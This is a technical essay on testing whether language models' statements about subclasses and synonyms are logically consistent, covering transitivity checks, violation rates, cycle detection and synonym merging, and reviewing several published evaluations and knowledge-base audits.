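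The number of chains depends on the shape of the graph, because a concept with s accepted subclasses and t accepted superclasses is in the middle of s × t chains. "Cell" has two direct subclasses in the example but no superclass, so it contributes none. If the model also accepted that every cell is an anatomical structure, that statement would add two chains. The same kind of statement about a concept with 500 direct subclasses would add 500.

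The number of conclusions grows quadratically with the length of the chain. A single line of n concepts has n − 1 premises and yields (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 conclusions, of which only n − 2 come from two-step chains of the original premises. For example, six concepts in a line give ten conclusions, four of them in the first round.

A checker doesn't need a separate test for long chains, because a model that violates transitivity on a long chain also violates it on some two-step chain, which repeating the two-step check will find. Suppose a model accepts every link from A₁ to Aₙ but doesn't accept that A₁ is a subclass of Aₙ. Let Aₖ be the first concept in the chain that the model doesn't accept as a superclass of A₁. The model then accepts that A₁ is a subclass of Aₖ₋₁ and that Aₖ₋₁ is a subclass of Aₖ, but not that A₁ is a subclass of Aₖ.

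### The violation rate

The natural summary of such a check is the violation rate:

$$V = \frac{\text{chains with two accepted premises and a failed conclusion}}{\text{chains with two accepted premises}}$$

A conclusion can count as failed if the model denies it, which gives a contradiction rate, or if the model does not accept it, which gives a gap rate. In the example, the contradiction rate is 1/4 and the gap rate is 2/4. A checker can count a conclusion reached by two chains once or twice, but it should count it the same way in the numerator and the denominator.

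A test can easily omit the condition that the model accepts both premises, and its result is then misleading. Suppose we test two models on the same 100 true chains, where model P knows the subject well and model Q knows little about it.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Chains with both premises accepted | 90 | 20 |
| Failed conclusions among those chains | 9 | 8 |
| Failed conclusions among the other chains | 4 | 60 |
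| Violation rate | 9/90 = 10% | 8/20 = 40% |
| Violations as a share of all chains | 9% | 8% |
| All failed conclusions as a share of all chains | 13% | 68% |

Dividing the violations by all 100 chains makes Q look slightly more consistent than P, because Q rarely accepts all the premises needed for a violation. Counting every failed conclusion makes Q look far worse than it is, because most of its failures occur on chains where it does not accept a premise. Only the violation rate measures how often each model fails to accept a conclusion after accepting its premises.

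The condition also changes what counts as a good score. Random yes-or-no answers would violate transitivity in one case out of eight, as in the calculation by Richardson and colleagues, but in half of the cases where both premises were answered yes. A gap rate of 10% is therefore much better than chance. But a model that answers yes to everything would score 0%, so the check must also include some false statements.

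### Tests that start from accepted premises

Evontree comes closest to the procedure above. Tu and colleagues apply an extra filter, based on synonyms, to the 24,276 confirmed subclass triples and use the remaining 14,169 as premises. Transitivity then yields 8,661 new conclusions. The model failed to confirm 1,396 of these, a gap rate of 16%. In their example of a gap, the model failed to confirm that skeletal muscle fibres are cells, which follows from two chains, one through muscle cell and one through myocyte.

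The other 84% of the conclusions passed the test, compared with 42% of the raw subclass triples. The model was therefore twice as likely to confirm a statement that followed from its firmest beliefs as one it had simply generated. The average ConfirmValue (the score for how firmly the model affirms a statement) was 0.44 for all the derived conclusions and 0.16 for the gaps, so it must have been about 0.50 for the conclusions that passed, the same as for the premises. In most cases, then, there is no sign that the model was less sure of a conclusion than of its premises.

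The 16% is a rate of gaps, not of contradictions. A conclusion has to pass on all four wordings, so one low score creates a gap. If failures on different wordings were independent, a failure rate of 4.3% per wording would produce a gap rate of 16%. The failures are probably correlated, in which case the rate per wording is higher. The premises were also selected for scoring well on every wording, in some cases partly through luck, while the conclusions were not. Some conclusions would therefore fall below the threshold even if the model were equally sure of everything.

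Nor does the average score reveal how many of the gaps are denials. If every score had a size of 0.4, for example, an average of 0.16 would mean that 70% leaned towards "True" and 30% towards "False", but many other mixtures have the same average. Tu and colleagues don't separate the two, since their aim was to find statements worth teaching the model. (Their judges rated about three-quarters of the gap conclusions correct.)

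Shani, Vreeken and Shahaf (2023), in *Towards Concept-Aware Large Language Models*, ran an earlier test on 100 everyday things, such as shoe, dog and table. They looked up the categories directly above and below each one in WordNet, a large hand-made dictionary of word relations. For shoe, these include footwear above and sandal below. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether a shoe is a type of footwear and whether a sandal is a type of shoe. If a model said yes to both, they asked it whether a sandal is a type of footwear. This too is a conditional measure, because it tests transitivity only when the model accepts both premises.

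BERT and T5, two older models that fill in blanks, completed sentences such as "A sandal is a type of ___", and an answer counted if it was among the model's top k guesses. GPT-3.5 did best on transitivity, slightly ahead of GPT-4, and BERT came close to both when k was about 15. All four models gave answers that violated transitivity on some chains.

I'd be a mistake to make much of this ranking.

 

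Each model was tested on a different set of chains, because each accepted different premises, and a model that accepts more obscure premises is also tested on harder conclusions. The sets were also fairly small. With 50 guesses allowed for the blank-filling models, the four models accepted between 30% and 83% of the links from an object to the category above it, and between 43% and 60% of the links from a more specific category to the object. Even at the top of both ranges, only about half of the chains would have two accepted premises if the links were independent. Allowing 50 guesses also means that common words like "animal" could appear among the guesses for almost any prompt. Shani and colleagues did at least check whether the GPT models tend to answer yes regardless of the question. They asked 200 questions about random pairs, such as whether a dishwasher is a type of tent, and the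 models never answered yes.

### Tests that start from a reference graph

Other tests take both premises and conclusions from a graph that people have already compiled. This makes it easy to generate thousands of questions, but the tests often don't check whether the model accepts the premises.

In *Reasoning about concepts with LLMs*, Uceda-Sosa, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2024) used a small hierarchy of medical specialists from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph maintained by volunteers. One path in the hierarchy runs from orthopaedic paediatric surgeon through paediatric surgeon and surgeon to medical specialist. They grouped yes/no questions into 119 clusters, each made up of questions that should get the same answer. If a model answers yes to some questions in a cluster and no to others, the cluster is inconsistent. If it gets every answer wrong, the cluster is incomplete, which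 suggests that the model lacks the knowledge.

Most of the clusters (96) test a single link in several wordings, such as "Is every surgeon a medical specialist?" and "Is a surgeon a type of medical specialist?" Another 12, the path clusters, test transitivity. The remaining 11 test property inheritance, the rule that whatever holds for every member of a class also holds for every member of its subclasses. For example, if a surgeon's field of occupation is surgery, an orthopaedic paediatric surgeon's should be surgery too.

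Nine open models from 2022 to 2023 answered the questions twice. The second time, the prompt also contained a list of statements that the models had missed. The table gives the number of inconsistent clusters before and after the list was added.

| Model | Path clusters (of 12), before → after | Property clusters (of 11), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | 2 → 3 | 4 → 3 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 2 → 0 | 4 → 0 |
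| Flan-UL2 | 4 → 0 | 6 → 3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2 → 0 | 4 → 1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2 → 0 | 5 → 1 |
| Falcon 180B | 2 → 0 | 4 → 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 → 0 | 4 → 0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 2 → 0 | 4 → 3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, compressed | 2 → 0 | 4 → 3 |

Before the addition, 17% to 33% of the path clusters and 36% to 55% of the property clusters were inconsistent. These percentages are imprecise because, with 12 clusters, each cluster accounts for 8 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for 2 inconsistent clusters out of 12 is about 2% to 48%. The data can't show that any of these models is better at transitivity than any other.

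An inconsistent path cluster also isn't necessarily a violation of transitivity. A model can give mixed answers without breaking the rule if it rejects a premise and accepts the conclusion, or if it gets one wording of a question wrong. This is more likely in larger clusters. Suppose a cluster contains twelve questions, four for each premise and four for the conclusion, and a model gives the expected answer 98.5% of the time, independently on each question. It would still give mixed answers on 17% of such clusters. The measure also counts some hedged answers as inconsistent. When asked whether an orthopaedic paediatric surgeon is an infection control physician, Mixtral replied that this was possible but not the surgeon's main field. Uceda-Sosa and colleagues call the answer technically correct but count it as inconsistent, because the model answered similar questions with a plain no.

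Property inheritance was harder than transitivity for every model, perhaps partly because many properties hold only for typical members of a class. Most people would agree that birds can fly, but penguins can't. Shani and colleagues, who mention this exception, found a similar weakness with everyday objects. When GPT-4 accepted a property of a general category such as footwear, it accepted the same property for a specific kind, such as sandals, 73% of the time. The rate rose to 85% when it also accepted the property for the category in between. Accepting the intermediate step thus seems to make a model more likely to accept the final one, though some properties are easier to affirm at every level.

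With the added statements, eight of the nine models became fully consistent on the path clusters. Across all 119 clusters, the share that was inconsistent or incomplete fell from 9–41% to 5–14%. But the statements were the cluster questions turned into assertions, such as "every orthopaedic surgeon is a surgeon", so a model could read an answer off the prompt without combining any facts. A test of inference would supply only the premises. Some models still gave mixed answers even with relevant facts in the prompt, and Flan-T5-XL did worse on the path clusters by one cluster.

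Uceda-Sosa and colleagues also tested whether models could use the hierarchy to apply policies. They wrote ten short policies, such as a rule that only paediatric surgeons may operate on patients under 18, and asked 14 questions per policy about which specialists it covered. Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct each got 19 of the 140 answers wrong. Mixtral's errors fell on fewer policies, so it gave a mix of right and wrong answers on only four of the ten, compared with six for Mistral. Models with the same accuracy can therefore differ in how many policies they apply inconsistently.

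### Larger tests and newer models

In a much larger follow-up, *Conceptual Diagnostics for Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models*, Uceda-Sosa, Chang and colleagues (2025) built more than 6,000 clusters with about 30,000 questions from eight parts of Wikidata, including dishes, software, home appliances and music genres. They tested 11 models from four families: DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and IBM's Granite. The newest, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, came out in early 2025.

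This time language models wrote the wordings, and the pipeline kept those that several models treated as equivalent within a domain. This filtering matters because a wording that makes sense in one domain can fail in another. For example, "Is every X a Y?" works in "Is every orthopaedic surgeon a surgeon?" but not in "Is every algebra a mathematics?" A transitivity cluster contains several wordings of each premise and of the conclusion.

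The models gave mixed answers on roughly 10% of the clusters. Neither larger models nor newer versions did noticeably better. On another 2% or so, a model gave uniform answers that disagreed with Wikidata, and in about 85% of those cases it denied a link that Wikidata contains. The 10% covers single links, negative statements, transitivity and property inheritance, so it isn't a violation rate for transitivity alone. It also can't be compared directly with the 2024 results, because the domains, the wordings and the mix of clusters all changed.

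Music genres showed far more inconsistency than the other domains, and here *Conceptual Diagnostics* uses the check to look for faults in the graph rather than in the models. The 100 links that most often conflicted with the models' answers accounted for 48.8% of all disagreements. Many of them concerned English folk and country music, jamgrass (a blend of bluegrass and jam-band music) and Christmas genres such as carols and hymns. Some Wikidata contributors treat "country music" as another name for folk music, while others use it for a specific North American genre. Links based on one sense then combine with links based on the other, and transitivity spreads the confusion to every subgenre.

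Such a list is useful to an editor who can't inspect every link by hand. It's weaker as evidence that the graph is wrong, because models trained on much the same text can share a mistake. The negative questions rely on the closed-world assumption, so a model is marked wrong if it affirms a true statement that is missing from Wikidata.

*Drowzee* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a testing system of the same name that generates questions using general logical rules. A logic program takes about 1.6 million facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata and derives new ones using rules that include negation, inversion and transitivity. The example of transitivity is about location: if Haruki Murakami is located in Kyoto and Kyoto is located in Japan, then he is located in Japan. The system turns the derived facts into questions and asks the model to answer each one and list the knowledge it used. Software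 then compares this explanation with the facts behind the question.

On 7,200 questions, the share of responses that Drowzee classed as hallucinations ranged from 24.7% for GPT-4 to 59.8% for the worst of the six models. Questions from the transitive rule triggered the most hallucinations. These figures are weak evidence about consistency because Drowzee doesn't first check whether the model accepts the premises. A model that lacks the fact of Murakami's connection with Kyoto will fail the question without contradicting itself. The models' explanations partly make up for the missing check. Li and colleagues attributed about half of the hallucinations to faulty inference and about 40% to false knowledge, with some overlap, but they used GPT-4 to sort them, and it was right in only about 71% of the 100 cases they checked by hand. Drowzee can also count a correct yes as a hallucination if the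 explanation matches poorly, and it accepts "I don't know" as an answer.

### Cycles

Some conflicts appear among the accepted statements even when the model has not rejected any conclusion that follows from them. For example, if a model accepts A → B → C → A, a checker that bans cycles can flag the cycle without querying the model again.

Tarjan's algorithm, a standard method from 1972, finds all such places in a graph. It divides the concepts into groups in which every concept can reach every other by following the arrows. A group with more than one member contains a cycle, and at least one of the accepted statements is wrong unless the group's members are all synonyms.

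The simplest cycle has two members, and a checker can look for it by reversing an accepted statement. Shani and colleagues tested asymmetry this way. When a model accepted that a sandal is a type of shoe, they asked whether a shoe is a type of sandal. All four models sometimes accepted both directions. The graph of medical specialists included 15 clusters of the same kind, with questions such as "Is every medical specialist a surgeon?"

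Cycles also occur in hierarchies that people make. Lo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Ontology Learning with Large Language Models*, trained a model to reproduce Wikipedia's category system, which may contain cycles. Their method generates a small piece of the hierarchy for each article and combines the pieces, weighting each link by the number of pieces that contain it. It deletes any link from a concept to itself, and where two concepts link to each other, it deletes the link with the lower weight. A cycle of three or more concepts remains unless one of its links is rare enough for a later filter to remove. A checker that looks only for two-way links would also miss these longer cycles.

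Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, based a whole measure of inconsistency on cycles, using questions about time and place. For a set of 20 historical items, say, they asked about every pair in both orders and drew an arrow from the earlier item to the later one. If the answers are consistent, some ordering of the items makes every arrow point forwards. Finding the ordering with the fewest backward arrows is computationally very hard, so they used an approximate one, sorted by the number of arrows pointing at each item. The score is

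$$I = \frac{\text{number of backward arrows}}{N(N-1)/2}$$

where N is the number of items. With three items and the arrows A → B → C → A, one arrow points backwards in the best ordering, and the score is 1/3. A model that always answered that the first-named item came earlier would produce arrows in both directions for every pair and score 100%.

On three sets of dates, DeepSeek-R1 had inconsistency scores between 1.1% and 9.5%, compared with 4.2% to 18.5% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length before answering. But o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, scored between 3.7% and 14.7% and did worse than the older GPT-4o on all three sets. The small models were far less consistent, and DeepSeek-V2-16B reached 89.7% when it compared the east-west positions of US states. None of the 12 models was fully consistent across the tasks. All of them predate the leading models of 2026, so these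 scores don't show how consistent current models are.

The results don't carry over directly to subclasses, because time is a total order, meaning that of any two events at different times, one comes first. If a model puts A before B and B before C but denies that A is before C, it has in effect put C before A, which creates a cycle. But in most pairs of concepts, neither is a subclass of the other. A model can accept that skeletal muscle fibres are muscle cells and that muscle cells are cells, yet deny both that skeletal muscle fibres are cells and that cells are skeletal muscle fibres. This breaks transitivity, but the graph of accepted statements contains no cycle. A search for cycles therefore catches every violation for dates but only some for subclasses, so a subclass checker still has to query the model about the derived conclusions.

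### Subclasses of disjoint classes

The other check of this kind looks for a concept that falls under two disjoint classes. Software collects each concept's direct and derived superclasses and checks whether the model has accepted any two of them as disjoint. Because subclasses inherit disjointness, a few statements near the top of the hierarchy cover everything below them. Evontree's 15 root concepts form 105 pairs, and the checker has to query the model about each pair because some roots overlap (an enzyme is a chemical, for instance).

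To establish that two classes A and B are disjoint, the checker has to ask whether anything can be both an A and a B. The 2024 test on medical specialists included questions such as "Is a surgeon a type of hypnotherapist?", where the right answer is no. That answer doesn't mean the two classes are disjoint, since one person could be both.

Blue-green algae show how a conflict could arise. Despite the name, they are bacteria, while biologists now generally reserve "algae" for organisms whose cells have a nucleus, called eukaryotes. A model might accept all of these statements:

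1. (blue-green alga, subclass of, alga)
2. (alga, subclass of, eukaryote)
3. (blue-green alga, subclass of, bacterium)
4. Nothing is both a bacterium and a eukaryote.

The first two statements imply that blue-green algae are eukaryotes, and the last two imply that they aren't. Since blue-green algae exist, at least one of the four statements is false. The ordinary transitivity check would also catch the conflict if the model answered no when asked whether blue-green algae are eukaryotes. If the model answers yes, its subclass statements obey transitivity, and only the disjointness check detects the error.

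## Checking synonym propagation

Transitivity connects different concepts, while synonym propagation connects different names for one concept. A model that accepts that myocytes are cells, and that "myocyte" is another word for "muscle cell", should also accept that muscle cells are cells. A checker can test this as follows:

1. Take each synonym pair (X, Y) that the model accepts.
2. For every accepted superclass Z of Y, derive (X, subclass of, Z). Do the same with X and Y swapped.
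3. Test the conclusions, flag the failures and repeat with the accepted ones, as in the transitivity check.

Step 2 works in both directions because synonymy is symmetric: if X is a synonym of Y, then Y is a synonym of X. A list extracted from a model often contains only one of the two statements. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem for other symmetric relations in GPTKB v1.5, the knowledge base extracted from GPT-4.1. Only 23% of the sibling statements and 16% of the spouse statements had a matching reverse statement. When asked for the missing reverse of 100 spouse statements, GPT-4.1 gave the right person only 9% of the time. A checker should therefore add the reversed synonym statement itself. It can also ask the model about both orders, since accepting only one shows a gap in the model's knowledge.

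### Substitution on either side

The rule as stated replaces the name on the subclass side. The same reasoning also works on the superclass side:

$$(A, \text{subclass of}, X) \land (X, \text{synonym of}, Y) \Rightarrow (A, \text{subclass of}, Y)$$

This version yields the statement missing from the closure in the muscle example, that skeletal muscle fibres are myocytes. A checker can get both versions without a separate synonym rule by replacing each synonym statement with two subclass statements, (X, subclass of, Y) and (Y, subclass of, X), and then applying transitivity. For example, "skeletal muscle fibres are muscle cells" and "muscle cells are myocytes" imply "skeletal muscle fibres are myocytes".

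In the following example, a model accepts that "muscle cell" and "myocyte" are synonyms and accepts the four subclass statements in the second column. A contractile cell is one that can shorten, and cardiac muscle cells are the muscle cells of the heart. The answers are invented.

| Side | Accepted statement | Conclusion to ask about | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subclass | Myocytes are cells | Muscle cells are cells | Accepted |
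| Subclass | Muscle cells are contractile cells | Myocytes are contractile cells | Unconfirmed |
| Superclass | Skeletal muscle fibres are muscle cells | Skeletal muscle fibres are myocytes | Denied |
| Superclass | Cardiac muscle cells are myocytes | Cardiac muscle cells are muscle cells | Accepted |

The check found two gaps, one of them a contradiction. It would not have found the contradiction using only the rule as stated, because finding it requires substituting a synonym for the superclass.

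As with transitivity, the violation rate counts only cases where the model accepts both premises, so a gap in its vocabulary, such as "myocyte", doesn't count as a violation.

The two names in a synonym pair don't make equally hard questions. "Cardiac muscle cells are muscle cells" is easy to affirm from the wording alone, while "cardiac muscle cells are myocytes" requires knowing what a myocyte is, so replacing a plain name with a technical one is probably the harder test. A checker that reports one overall rate should also report the rate for each direction of replacement, because many easy questions could hide failures on the hard ones.

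### Which pairs count as synonyms

Evontree asks the model directly whether one name is "an exact synonym" of the other. Funk and colleagues instead treated two concepts as synonyms if each was a subconcept of the other, which required no extra question because their program already asked about both directions. But GPT-3.5 often answered yes in both directions for concepts that weren't synonyms, so the program also asked whether people typically use the two names interchangeably. If the answer was no, the program asked which of the two was a subcategory of the other and kept only that link. This caught many, but not all, of the false synonyms.

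Comparing names is a poor substitute for asking these questions. GPT-3.5 produced both "chocolate porters" and "chocolaty porters" as kinds of beer, which look like two spellings of one name. But it described the first as brewed with added chocolate or cocoa and the second as having only a chocolate-like aroma. On the other hand, the goat hierarchy listed "Nigerian Dwarf" and "Dwarf Nigerian" as different goats.

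Comparing the answers to the direct question and the two subclass questions can also reveal contradictions. If concepts are sets of instances, affirming both subclass statements while denying that the names stand for the same concept is a contradiction. Calling two names synonyms while denying that one is a subclass of the other is also a contradiction.

### One step at a time, or one big cluster

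A concept can have more than two names. If a model accepts that A is a synonym of B and that B is a synonym of C, a checker can use one-step substitution or merging. One-step substitution copies superclasses only between names that the model has directly accepted as synonyms, and the checker queries the model about each conclusion before using it again. Merging puts all linked names into one cluster and treats them as a single concept.

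A checker that merges synonyms needs to ask far fewer questions. Five names with four superclasses between them allow 20 subclass statements, and the checker has to ask about only four. However, it assumes the other 16, which are the statements that could have revealed an inconsistency. Merging is useful for building a tidy knowledge base, but it skips much of what a consistency check should test.

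A checker could merge the names and still test all 20 statements. This produces more flags, but it never finds an inconsistent model that the one-step check would have missed. As with long subclass chains, if the model accepts a superclass for one name in a chain of synonyms but not for another, two directly linked names between them must differ, and the one-step check finds that failure. A one-step flag also involves only three statements, whereas a flag from the merged cluster could be due to any link in the chain.

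Merging also assumes that synonymy is transitive, which is true of exact synonyms but may not be true of a model's judgements. Manino, Rozanova and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models*. They trained a version of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, to classify pairs of words. One part of the model predicted whether two words were synonyms, and another predicted whether they stood in a hypernym relation, which is the relation between a general word like "tree" and a specific one like "pine". They drew random triplets of words, kept those in which the model affirmed the relation between the first and second words and between the second and third, and counted how often it failed to affirm the relation between the first and third.

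| Language | Synonym violations | Hypernym violations |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.9% | 72.3% |
| German | 76.0% | 71.3% |
| Chinese | 61.0% | 60.6% |
| Italian | 65.9% | 74.1% |

These rates are very high, but random triplets are an unusually hard test. Few random pairs of words are synonyms, so even a fairly accurate classifier will accept more false pairs than true ones. If each word has two synonyms among 1,000 candidates, and the classifier accepts both along with 5% of the rest, it accepts about 52 words, 50 of them wrongly. Most chains of two accepted pairs would then consist of errors, which have no reason to be transitive. If acceptance were random, the violation rate would be about 95%, so the rates that Manino and colleagues found suggest some consistency. The model is also much older and smaller than current ones, and it classified isolated words instead of answering questions.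 The results are mostly of historical interest, but they show how badly merging can go wrong when the synonym judgements are loose.

### How errors spread through a cluster

Suppose each synonym link is right 91% of the time and the errors are independent. The names at the two ends of a chain are reliably synonyms only if every link between them is right.

| Links in the chain | Chance that all are right |
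|---|---|
| 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 10 | 39% |

The 91% comes from GPTKB 2.0, where Hu and colleagues found nine false merges in a sample of 100 differently named aliases. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 95%, so a chain of three links would hold between 59% and 86% of the time. Evontree's confirmed synonym triples were 87.5% accurate, which gives 67% for three links. Errors probably cluster around certain names, so some chains will be much more reliable than this and others much less.

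The number of false synonym pairs created by a wrong link depends on the cluster's shape as well as its size. GPTKB 2.0 compares each new name with the entity's label and description, so its clusters resemble stars, with every alias linked to the centre and any two aliases at most two links apart. In a star with ten names, one wrong link makes nine of the 45 possible pairs false, because the misplaced alias is paired with each of the other names. In a chain of ten names, a wrong link in the middle joins two groups of five and creates 25 false pairs.

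Some clusters in GPTKB 2.0 are very large. The United States has 128 names, the Academy Award for Best Cinematography has 109, and Minister of Defence has 77. One Oscar category seems unlikely to have 109 names, so some of these are probably false merges. If the 9% error rate applied to the United States, about 11 of its aliases would be wrong, though the rate may well be lower for such a familiar entity. Matches between identical labels were more reliable, with 98 out of 100 correct. The program also failed to merge some names that belong together. About 5% of the sampled entities still had a duplicate among the 20 entries with the most similar labels.

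One false link can cause serious errors even in a small cluster. Tu and colleagues give "muscle cell" and "muscle fibre" as an example of synonyms, although biologists often use "muscle fibre" only for the cells of skeletal muscle. If a model also accepts "muscle fibre" as a synonym of "skeletal muscle fibre", merging puts all three names and "myocyte" into one cluster. Cardiac muscle cells are muscle cells, so the merged graph falsely classifies them as skeletal muscle fibres. With one-step substitution, the checker would first query the model on whether cardiac muscle cells are muscle fibres. If the model answers no, the checker raises a flag and the error spreads no further.

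Merging relation names causes similar problems. GPTKB v1.5 grouped relations with similar names, and Ghosh and colleagues found that it had combined "founder" with "founder of". The triples (Microsoft, founder, Bill Gates) and (Bill Gates, founder of, Microsoft) state the same fact, but after the merge, Microsoft and Bill Gates can each appear to have founded the other.

### Cycles in a medical vocabulary

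People who compile vocabularies by hand have the same difficulty. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) combines many medical vocabularies. It groups terms with the same meaning into a single concept, which gets all of their hierarchical links. In *Circular Hierarchical Relationships in the UMLS*, Bodenreider examined the 2001 edition, which had about 800,000 concepts and several million links between them. He found about 13,000 links from a concept to itself, 1,800 pairs of concepts that were each above the other in the hierarchy, and 120 longer cycles.

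Many of these arose because the compilers had defined the links between terms but applied them to whole concepts. One case involves fever:

1. In one vocabulary, fever of unknown origin falls under fever.
2. In another vocabulary, "fever, unspecified" falls under fever of unknown origin.
3. The UMLS treats "fever" and "fever, unspecified" as synonyms.

Synonym propagation turns the last two statements into "fever is a subclass of fever of unknown origin". This is false, since doctors can explain most fevers, and it forms a cycle with the first statement. No vocabulary contains a cycle on its own, so the conflict appears only when the merged concept links them.

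Other cycles arose because some vocabularies were more detailed than others. One vocabulary distinguished the infection actinomycotic mycetoma from its most common form, which affects the foot. The UMLS put both terms into one concept, so the link between them became a link from the concept to itself. *Reuse of terminological resources for efficient ontological engineering in Life Sciences* also describes chronic childhood arthritis, which the UMLS listed as its own parent and child. Conventions also conflicted, since some vocabularies place citrates under citric acid and others do the reverse.

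The UMLS is only a partial analogy for a language model's subclass statements, because its hierarchies also include relations such as "part of". The source vocabularies specified the kind of relation for only about a quarter of the links. A cycle in the UMLS can therefore come from mixing relations as well as from a bad synonym.

The example still suggests a useful test, which is to merge the synonyms and then look for links from a cluster to itself and for cycles between clusters. A link from a cluster to itself is a contradiction only if subclasses must be strict, meaning narrower than the class above them, because every set is a subset of itself. Evontree's extraction prompt specifies strict subclasses, so if the model lists myocyte as a subclass of muscle cell and also accepts the two names as synonyms, at least one of those statements is wrong.

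Cycles are rare, but Bodenreider found that an "astonishingly large" number of concepts had one somewhere among their ancestors. He proposed deleting all links from a concept to itself and breaking two-way links by a series of rules. One rule deletes the link from a supposed parent if the concept has another parent, and he acknowledged that it could easily remove correct links. A later study, *Auditing hierarchical cycles to locate other inconsistencies in the UMLS*, criticised deleting links whether or not they were correct. It proposed a method for finding and removing only the wrong ones, mainly in cycles of three concepts.

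### Triangles as a filter

Evontree doesn't actually use synonym propagation to look for gaps. All of its gaps come from transitivity, and it uses the synonym rule earlier, to select the premises. A subclass triple that has passed the acceptance test counts as reliable only if it belongs to a closed triangle, which consists of two subclass triples and one synonym triple. For example, these three confirmed triples form a triangle:

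1. (muscle cell, synonym of, myocyte)
2. (myocyte, subclass of, cell)
3. (muscle cell, subclass of, cell)

If the model had confirmed only the first two, the third would be a gap, because the synonym rule implies it. Evontree would not report this gap, but it would drop "myocytes are cells" from the premises unless another triangle contained it. Its results therefore don't provide a violation rate for synonym propagation. The dropped triples include both those whose partner the model failed to confirm and those about concepts with no confirmed synonym, which can't form a triangle under the rule as stated.

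The filter kept 14,169 of the 24,276 confirmed subclass triples. The two judge models rated 74.8% of the kept triples correct, compared with 72.6% before filtering. If these percentages hold for all the triples, about 7,000 of the 10,100 discarded triples (70%) were correct. On that estimate, the filter kept 60% of the correct triples and 54% of the incorrect ones, only slightly better than deleting triples at random. The earlier acceptance test was far more selective, keeping 63% of the correct triples and 22% of the incorrect ones.

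Tu and colleagues expected more from the filter. They argue that errors are rare in the text a model learns from, so three statements that support one another are extremely unlikely to all be wrong. But more than a quarter of the confirmed subclass triples were wrong. Another problem is that they assume three separate errors are needed.

If the two names really are synonyms, the two subclass statements mean the same thing, so they are either both true or both false. One error is therefore enough to produce a false triangle. Suppose a model wrongly accepts that muscle cells are a kind of tissue. Because it correctly treats "myocyte" as a synonym of "muscle cell", it also accepts that myocytes are a kind of tissue. The three statements are consistent, and the filter keeps both false ones. The better a model handles synonyms, the more reliably it will repeat its errors under every name.

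If errors under the two names were independent, the filter should have raised accuracy from 72.6% to about 87%, by a rough calculation. The acceptance test passes correct subclass triples about 2.9 times as often as incorrect ones, so each independent pass multiplies the odds that a triple is correct by 2.9. A confirmed triple starts with odds of 0.726 to 0.274, or about 2.65. A second pass under another name would raise these to about 7.7, a probability of 88%. The estimate drops to about 87% because 12.5% of confirmed synonym triples are wrong, assuming a second pass adds nothing in those cases. Accuracy was actually 74.8%, which suggests that the second answer mostly repeated the first, unless the triples in triangles were less accurate than the others to begin with.

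Tu and colleagues also report a result in the same study that is more favourable to the filter, with accuracy of 55.7% without it and 74.6% with it. They describe these as figures for all the conclusions derived by transitivity, but elsewhere they give 80.3% for those conclusions and 74.6% for the gaps, so the comparison probably concerns the gaps. A filter could plausibly matter more there. If a model accepts a false premise, it will often reject the absurd conclusions that follow, and these show up as gaps. A false statement about a broad concept also enters many chains, so removing a few could eliminate many false conclusions. This would explain how the filter made the premises only 2 points more accurate but the gaps 19 points more accurate.

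The derived conclusions were also more accurate (80.3%) than the premises they came from (74.8%), which is possible because a conclusion can be right even when a premise is wrong. Conclusions link a concept to a broader class, and broad claims are easier to get right. Suppose a model classifies penicillin as an enzyme, which is false, and enzymes as chemicals. The conclusion that penicillin is a chemical is still true.

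### Whether models treat aliases alike

The most direct evidence on newer models comes from questions about named entities, not classes. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) introduces RedirectQA, a test built from Wikipedia's redirect pages, which send a reader who types "NYT" to the article on The New York Times. Each of its 14,672 facts has a question that uses the article's title and at least one otherwise identical question that uses a redirect name. The redirects fall into three groups: alternative names and abbreviations, spelling variants, and common errors.

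Some answers changed with the name used in the question. When asked for David Guetta's occupation, the open model Pythia-12B correctly answered that he is a DJ, but it answered that Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, is an actor. It sometimes did better with the less official name. It identified the footballer José García Castro as a baseball player, but gave the right sport when the question used the name Pepillo II.

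All 13 models gave some answers that were right under one name and wrong under another. They were most consistent under small spelling changes, such as a missing full stop in a person's initials, and least consistent under alternative names and abbreviations, especially abbreviations made of initials. In several model families the larger models were more consistent, but not always, and instruction-trained models such as GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 3 were not fully consistent either. In a preliminary test on an older set of questions, Pythia-12B got one version right and the other wrong for 23.7% of the pairs. None of the 13 models is from 2026, so the rate for current models may be quite different.

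The test doesn't require the model to identify the two names as the same entity, so the 23.7% isn't a violation rate for synonym propagation. If Pythia-12B hasn't learned that Jack Back is David Guetta, different answers about the two names don't conflict. Nishida and colleagues separately tested the model on whether pairs of names referred to the same entity, and its accuracy was only modest, so unrecognized synonyms probably account for some of the changed answers.

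The measure can also miss inconsistencies, because it compares only whether the two answers are correct. Two different wrong answers therefore count as consistent. If a model calls the same person an actor under one name and a priest under another, and he is neither, the test records no inconsistency. A synonym check would flag this case if the model denied that the person was an actor when asked under the second name.

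How often a name appears in the training data explains part of the difference. For the ten models with public training data, Nishida and colleagues counted how often each name appeared and how often each entity appeared under any of its names. Both counts predicted accuracy. For Pythia-12B's answers about redirect names, accuracy had a correlation of 0.15 with the entity's total count after controlling for the particular name's count, and 0.06 with the name's count after controlling for the total. Both are weak, but they suggest that what a model learns about an entity under one name partly carries over to its other names, since the total count shouldn't matter if the model stored separate facts for each name.

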